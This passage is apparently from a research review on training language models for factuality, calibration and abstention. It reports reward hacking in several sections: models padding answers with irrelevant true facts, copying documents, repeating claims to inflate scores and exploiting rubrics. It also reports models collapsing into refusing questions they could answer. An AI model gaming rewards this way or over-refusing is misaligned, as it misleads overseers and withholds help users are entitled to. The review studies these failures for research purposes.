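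The tuned models also wrote in a different style, with simpler, more direct sentences and less storytelling. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the reference-trained model's answers as less conversational than the SFT model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Each model was trained and tested on only one kind of task, so the study could not show whether tuning had made it worse at following other instructions.

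### Ranking the model's own answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to general instructions, starting with a pilot on biographies using Llama-2 7B. The base model's FActScore rose from 39.1 to 55.4 when it could consult documents from a search system, so the biographies it wrote this way looked like ideal training material.

Training on retrieval-backed biographies made the model less factual. SFT on them gave a factuality score of 35.7, compared with 37.9 for SFT on biographies the model had written unaided. The difference was much larger with DPO. When the retrieval-backed biographies were the preferred answers and the model's own were the rejected ones, the score fell to 23.5, and false claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography. When the model wrote both answers and FActScore ranked them, the score rose to 41.6. This is probably because the retrieved documents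 contained facts the model had never learned, and training a model on unknown facts encourages it to make up claims. Ranking the model's own answers instead rewards it for the facts it already states correctly.

The full method, for Llama-2 70B, applies this finding only to instructions that call for facts, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee", and not to requests such as one for a story about a pig on the moon. The model first sorted the instructions into these two groups. SFT then used the base model's own answers for factual instructions and human answers for the rest. In the DPO stage, every instruction had pairs of answers that the model had ranked by how well they followed the instruction. Factual instructions also had pairs ranked by the share of correct claims, but the researchers dropped any of these pairs whose two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

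| Llama-2 70B version | FActScore, biographies | True claims | False claims | Win rate against standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, DPO for factuality only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on factuality than standard training and followed general instructions about as well. Training only for factuality gave a similar score but made the answers less helpful. When the DPO stage applied factuality pairs to every instruction instead of sorting the instructions first, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

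FLAME reduced the damage from standard training, but its score is still lower than the base model's, and its biographies contain about twice as many false claims. Part of the difference is due to length, since the FLAME model also states ten more true facts per biography. When asked about an obscure actor, the FLAME model wrote a shorter answer with fewer errors than the model with standard training, whose answer was detailed and largely wrong.

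### Correcting preference labels

Another approach keeps ordinary preference data and repairs it. If labelers prefer a confident answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a plain "Canberra", DPO trains the model towards the mistake. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, introduced F-DPO, which labels each answer as accurate or not and swaps the pair if the preferred answer is the only false one. It also changes the DPO loss:

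$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

As in DPO, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen answer is accurate and the rejected one false, and 0 if both have the same label. The researchers set the penalty $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta=0.1$ and the chosen answer's log-ratio is already 5 higher than the rejected one's, ordinary DPO would update the model on this pair at 38% of full strength. With the penalty, the value inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(5-100)=-9.5$, so the update stays at almost full strength. Training therefore keeps pushing the accurate and false answers apart long after ordinary DPO's updates would have become small.

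The training set had 45,000 pairs, some containing errors that a language model had inserted into correct answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for accuracy. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, while F-DPO lowered it in six. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was 0.424 before training, 0.302 after DPO and 0.084 after F-DPO.

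The GPT-4o-mini judge had also labelled the training data, so the model may have partly learned the judge's preferences. The judge's factuality scores also reflected qualities other than accuracy. It gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, because the answer promoted illegal acts, and 9 to a refusal. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030. The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-14B, which improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where the right answers don't depend on the judge. Ordinary DPO lowered that figure to 47.2%.

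### Scoring answers during training

Online reinforcement learning, unlike DPO, needs a score for every new answer the model writes during training, so the scorer has to be fast. It also has to be hard to exploit, because training pushes the model toward whatever answers score well.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, wanted to use this kind of training on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Such models are good at mathematics but often worse on facts. Across six tests of long answers, 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims were correct, compared with 44.7% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. To score answers, they used VeriScore, which checks individual claims with Google Search, and ran its steps in parallel to cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

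Their reward for a properly formatted answer has three parts:

$$R(y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to the share of claims that are correct. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, which should keep the answer relevant and helpful.

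The first term alone favours short answers. An answer with five claims, all correct, scores 5/6, or 0.83. One with forty claims, thirty of them correct, scores 30/41, or 0.73, although it contains six times as many true facts. With $\lambda=0.01$, the detail term is too small to reverse the order. With $\lambda=0.1$, the longer answer scores higher, at 1.08 to 1.01.

### Drifting off topic

Rewarding detail creates another problem, because a model can earn the reward with correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model that recited the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question would score even higher on the first two terms.

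The researchers tested combinations of the three terms on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages over the six tests. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

| Reward | Correct claims | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
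| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model that scored highest on factuality gave the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. It had padded them with true statements of little relevance. Adding the relevance term lowered accuracy by a few points but made the answers more helpful than the original model's. The main model therefore omits the detail term. Its answers still contained 23% more true claims than before training. DPO reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

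A small relevance term may not be enough, however. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a reward built from the numbers of supported and total claims plus a relevance term. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the accuracy term outweighed the relevance term. For every method that gave long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such filler. In another method, KnowRL, the factuality part of the reward had no effect on open questions, because it looked up Wikipedia pages by title and the questions had no titles.

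Models can game the score in other ways. If an answer has to be faithful to supplied documents, copying them is safest, as GPT-2 did when OpenAI trained it to summarise. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that faithfulness rewards still encourage copying, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. A model can also repeat an easy fact in different words to raise its count of true claims. The reward for the medical model in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) guards against this by grouping claims with the same meaning and scoring one from each group. It also gives more weight to claims central to the answer.

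### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Counting true claims gives trivia the same weight as essential facts, so newer rewards compare the answer with a checklist of what it should cover.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a checklist of facts for each question from the model's own knowledge. They asked the base model each question eight times, extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. They also trained a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate, without a search, whether new claims were true. During reinforcement learning, an answer earned rewards for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it and for making claims that the small model rated as true. Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds with the steps running in parallel, compared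 with 10.6 seconds for FActScore.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the truth reward alone raised FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6%. But it lowered recall, a measure of how many true facts an answer includes, from 0.66 to 0.37 on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles. The checklist rewards alone gave recall of 0.68 but made the LongWiki answers slightly less accurate. Combining all the rewards gave a FActScore of 61.2%, lower than with the truth reward alone, but the answers were much more complete, with recall of 0.68.

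Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had stronger models write the checklists. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points a good answer should cover, marking some as required, and another model merged the lists. If $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points are present, the coverage score is $0.8\,r_c/r_t$. Once all the required points are present, optional points can add up to 0.2. The best-balanced reward was

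$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C_{\text{rub}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

where $C_{\text{rub}}$ is the coverage score and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. $G$ is 1 only if the answer has no unsupported sentence at all.

A thorough answer that has a coverage score of 0.9 and wins the judge's comparison, but contains one unsupported sentence, earns 0.36 + 0.1, or 0.46. Without that sentence, it would earn 0.96. A terse answer that covers one of five required points without error, and loses the comparison, earns 0.5 + 0.06, or 0.56. The terse answer scores only slightly higher than the flawed one, and the reward strongly favors answers that are both complete and accurate. If $G$ were the whole reward, the terse answer would earn 1 and the flawed one 0.

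The researchers compared five rewards on two small models. For Qwen3-4B, the table shows the average result on four tests of whether its answers were supported, and its win rate on creative writing against a fixed competitor.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual claims per answer | Creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
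| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and judge's preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, checklist and judge's preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less, and the model became worse at creative writing, which it was not being trained for. In early runs with the other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers had to penalise very short ones. Only the reward with all three parts improved both models on supported answers and on creative writing.

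Models can also learn to exploit the checklists, or rubrics, used to score their answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models earned higher rubric scores while their answers became less accurate, relevant and concise, because the rubrics listed good things to include but left out many possible faults. Stronger judges reduced this problem but didn't solve it. Even when a judge applied the rubric correctly, an answer could beat another on the rubric but lose to it when the same kind of judge compared their overall quality.

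### Checking each step of the reasoning

Rewards for the final answer don't penalize false statements in the reasoning that leads to it. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. Their method, FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with supplied evidence. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think".

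These scores change the advantages that GRPO assigns. Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of +1.7. Ordinary GRPO would make every token in it more probable, including those in a false sentence. FSPO gives the tokens in the false sentence −1.7 instead. Likewise, if a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, the tokens in its true sentences get +0.6. The average sentence score is also part of the reward, so the model can learn even from a group of answers that are all wrong.

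Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Any reinforcement learning on such problems would probably produce much of the gain in mathematics. But FSPO also did better than ordinary GRPO on the same data, both in mathematics and at distinguishing true answers from false ones. FSPO needs evidence for each factual question during training, and using more than 2,000 such questions brought no further improvement.

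### Missing knowledge and missed errors

None of these rewards can supply a fact the model has never learned. When training increases the number of true claims, as Tian and colleagues' did, it mostly draws out knowledge the model already had. Li, Wang and colleagues deliberately designed their method so that the model would express what it knows and not learn new facts. A model asked about something it doesn't know can leave out the claim, admit that it does not know or consult an outside source.

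Wang and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked models for biographies without giving them any documents. With every reward they tried, fewer than 1% of Qwen3-4B's biographies were free of unsupported sentences. They attributed this to the model's lack of knowledge about the people. The distilled DeepSeek model did better with some rewards, but mainly by writing very little. In its best case, it made three to five claims per biography and covered at most 5% of the checklist.

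Errors in the checker also limit this training, because a false claim that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a true one. If the checker uses Wikipedia as its reference, a model can gain reward for repeating an outdated article and lose reward for stating a true fact that the article omits. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two common designs for reinforcement learning on long answers: a graded reward based on VeriScore and an all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved evidence. Both depend on the checker in this way.

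A human check of Tian and colleagues' models showed that an imperfect checker can still be useful. But human checking is expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer, and Chen and colleagues did not use it. They used different models for training and final scoring to make overfitting to one checker less likely, though this would not reveal an error that both sets missed.

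## How can a model be trained to admit that it does not know?

Developers can teach a model to abstain by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a right one. In one experiment, this more than halved the share of false answers, though the model gave slightly fewer right answers than one trained only for accuracy. In another experiment, the same scores led a model to abstain on every question. A model also needs good calibration to abstain at the right moments, and fine-tuning often damages calibration.

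### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing scores higher however small $p$ is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the paper, gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of getting the point.

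Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. They choose a confidence threshold $t$ and make a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

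$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds $t$ and abstain otherwise. At $t=0.5$, a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 40% sure loses 0.2. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average. It needs to be 95% sure to gain half a point.

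The table applies both penalties to results that OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at $t=0.5$ | Score at $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −212 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors as the other model. It scores far lower under either penalty. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which is higher than both models score under either penalty.

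The comparison is a little unfair, because neither model was told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison.

### Facts without a pattern

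The same paper explains why a base model makes things up in the first place, even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Any base model can do the sorting, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

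Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share it misclassifies when sorting an equal mix of valid and false statements. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A birthday has 364 false dates for each true one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. $\delta$ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with badly scaled probabilities could lower its loss just by rescaling them. So if the model misclassifies 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

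Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which make correct spellings easy to tell from incorrect ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears only once in the training text estimates the share the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A fine-tuned model can have a lower error rate by abstaining.

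### Objections

Models give some false answers for reasons other than guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. Models also repeat misconceptions from their training text, agree with users' mistakes and lose facts they had learned. A penalty for wrong answers prevents such errors only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong.

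Benchmarks also affect training only indirectly, because developers want high scores. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations, and the paper does not measure how strongly the desire for high scores affects training. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, where the scoring rule is the training signal.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into three categories is crude. Their definition counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a wholly invented one, and the scoring has no category for an answer that hedges or asks the user what they meant. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's score when its search fails.

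Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical objection in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A rational test-taker can use the penalty rule to decide when to answer, but a model learns through many small adjustments, which can push it past the threshold until it abstains on questions it could have answered.

### Measuring calibration

To apply a threshold, a model needs an estimate of its chance of being right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources for this estimate: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another, and users see only the text.

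The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 70% of them are right. It gives another 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 55% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

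A low ECE isn't enough for good abstention. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For this model it would be 0.5, the same as chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This model would score 0.21, and a model with 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one would score 0.

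### Fine-tuning makes models overconfident

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes a chart, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, that compares the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The two match closely in the pretrained model but much less closely after reinforcement learning.

Newer models follow the same pattern. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned models from three families on free-form questions from TriviaQA. Every fine-tuned model was worse calibrated than its base. The paper also tested OLMo 2 after each training stage and found that every form of post-training made calibration worse.

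Each base model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a harder set of questions from real searches.

| Fine-tuned model | Own confidence, TriviaQA | Base model's confidence, TriviaQA | Own confidence, Natural Questions | Base model's confidence, Natural Questions |
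|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The answers are the same in each pair of columns, so the difference comes from the confidence alone. But the base models are still badly calibrated on the harder questions.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raises confidence further. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question. On a competition test, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate, but the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

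This follows from the objective, the expected reward, which is the total probability that the model gives to right answers. Nothing in it rewards uncertainty, and the model can maximise it by putting all the probability on a single right answer. A model that has learned to be this certain on its training problems is likely to be just as certain on new problems that it gets wrong.

Adding a calibration term to the reward improves calibration but lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues show that for an overconfident model, the two goals push the parameters in opposite directions. Their method, DCPO, has the model state its confidence after its answer and trains the answer and the stated confidence on separate rewards. The confidence reward also uses the share of correct answers in the whole group, which is a steadier signal than whether a single answer is correct. Across five mathematics tests,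 DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and cut the original model's expected calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

Sycophancy is another possible cause of overconfidence, but the one direct test is inconclusive. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

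It's hard to say how well calibrated the leading commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Teaching "I don't know" by example

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). R-Tuning (2024) changes the target answer to "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the knowledge. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that asks the model each training question 256 times and changes the target to "I don't know" if every answer is wrong.

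This training reduced false answers in the main tests, but the model also learned to abstain where it had no reason to. After R-Tuning on factual questions, one model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The labels also describe what one model knew at one moment, so developers have to make new labels for each model, and the labels can become outdated during training.

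### A reward for abstaining

TruthRL uses GRPO with three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. Wei and colleagues compared this with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

Suppose the model writes two responses to a question, an abstention and a false answer. With the binary reward, both get −1. The group average is −1 too, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the three-way reward, they get 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. Training then makes the abstention more likely.

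If the group instead contains a right answer and an abstention, the three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of −1. In larger groups, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever false answers outnumber right ones. This is the penalty rule with $t=0.5$, applied to the model's own attempts.

Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions. The model received documents from a search system along with the questions.

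| Training | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward cut false answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and produced more right answers than the untrained model. The binary reward produced 3.7 percentage points more right answers than the three-way reward, but twice as many false ones. The three-way reward is better if a false answer does more than about 0.18 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

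Without search, the binary reward raised Llama's false answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, averaged over four benchmarks, and its right answers from 32.1% to 36.7%. The three-way reward lowered false answers to 20.5%, with 31.0% right. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the model was the same and only the reward for abstaining differed.

The model trained with three rewards mostly abstained where it should. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained with SFT or the binary reward gave false answers to nearly all of them. Training with three rewards also slightly raised the share of correct answers on GSM8K, from 83.0% to 84.6%, whereas R-Tuning lowered it. The share of false answers on CRAG was between 18% and 20% with each of three judge models, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge.

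Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If an abstention earns $a$, answering pays when $p-(1-p)>a$, or $p>(1+a)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model moved in the expected direction each time. Most of the cost in right answers came with the highest threshold.

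### When a model abstains on everything

In other experiments the same reward worked much less well. Even in Wei and colleagues' own experiments, Qwen2.5-7B without search abstained on about two-thirds of CRAG and 91% of MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on Natural Questions with the three-way reward. Qwen's share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83.0% of questions. In a run with small training batches, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

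Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, most groups that contain abstentions also contain false answers but no correct ones. In a group with six false answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.7. The model therefore abstains more before it has had much chance to improve its answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the group provides no training signal to try answering again.

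The KL penalty might seem a safeguard, since it should pull the model back towards its old behaviour. Che and colleagues show why it can fail. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, $v=\log(P/(1-P))$ and $v_0$ the value of $v$ before training. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and the model's answer is right with probability $q$, training pushes $v$ by

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,q-(1-q)\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

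The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score for answering, and the last comes from the KL penalty. The factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies the whole bracket. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so the effects of the reward and the penalty shrink together and training barely changes how often the model answers.

This alone would make the model abstain only on questions it usually gets wrong. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it to abstain on hard ones also makes it more likely to abstain on easy ones. Che and colleagues predict that if this happens, and if answering everything would lose points on average, the model will collapse into abstaining on every question. The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve makes the model look as if it is improving.

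They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

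GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions with a reward of 0 and one is a false answer with a reward of $-\lambda$. The mean is $-\lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$, so the false answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, for any positive $\lambda$. If that answer were right instead, its advantage would be +2.6. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the model learns to answer when it is at least 50% confident, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90%.

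TruthRL's success is compatible with this. Its penalty was already 1, and Che and colleagues point out that training data with search results may give answering a positive average reward.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

KARL bases the reward for abstaining on the group of responses to the same question. If at least one response is right, the question counts as solvable and an abstention gets −1, like a false answer. If none is right, an abstention gets +1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, which gives the model time to improve its answers. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for all questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because training had no abstentions left to reward.

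| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL recovered many of the right answers that the three-way reward had lost, but it also gave more false ones. By these figures, it does better than the three-way reward if a false answer is penalized less than 1.5 times as much as a right one is rewarded. Its definition of "solvable" is generous, because one right answer in eight tries is enough. A model that is right only 20% of the time has an 83% chance of meeting that standard, and the reward would then punish it for abstaining.

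Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make a gentler correction. They keep TruthRL's rewards and add $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are right. With one right answer and five wrong ones, $\hat p$ is 1/6 and each abstention gains 0.67. With five right and one wrong, each abstention loses 0.67. They first tried changing the reward itself, but that shifted the group average, weakened the signal for rare right answers and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The benefit was small. TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, with one training run per method.

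Models that search the web in several steps are especially prone to learn to refuse, because refusing lets them skip the search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from scratch with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for refusing. It refused 99.9% of the time, although an agent trained with no reward for refusing reached 49% accuracy, and so an average reward about ten times as high.

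Zhang and colleagues set the refusal reward separately for each question. They estimate the model's success rate $p$ on the question and reward a refusal with $1-p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor. If $p$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 1, refusing earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average, so the model should refuse. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, refusing earns only 0.21, so the model should try to answer. A further adjustment lowers the refusal reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected. For an agent already trained to search with SFT, the method raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model might refuse more often on minority cultures or less common languages, where it knows less.

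Che and colleagues would take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only when people use the model. The training reward is

$$R=\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but it isn't enough by itself. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% would earn 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% would earn 1. With $\alpha=2$, the first earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1, so getting more answers right pays. With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

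This repair addresses the cause that Che and colleagues identified, but they tested it only on Qwen2.5 models and short questions, with a training mix built to provoke the collapse. They also read the confidence from the model's internal state, so confidence stated in words might work less well. The tests of the other three repairs differed, so their results can't be ranked against each other. All of this work largely leaves out long answers, which mix things the model knows with things it doesn't.

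### Leading models in late 2026

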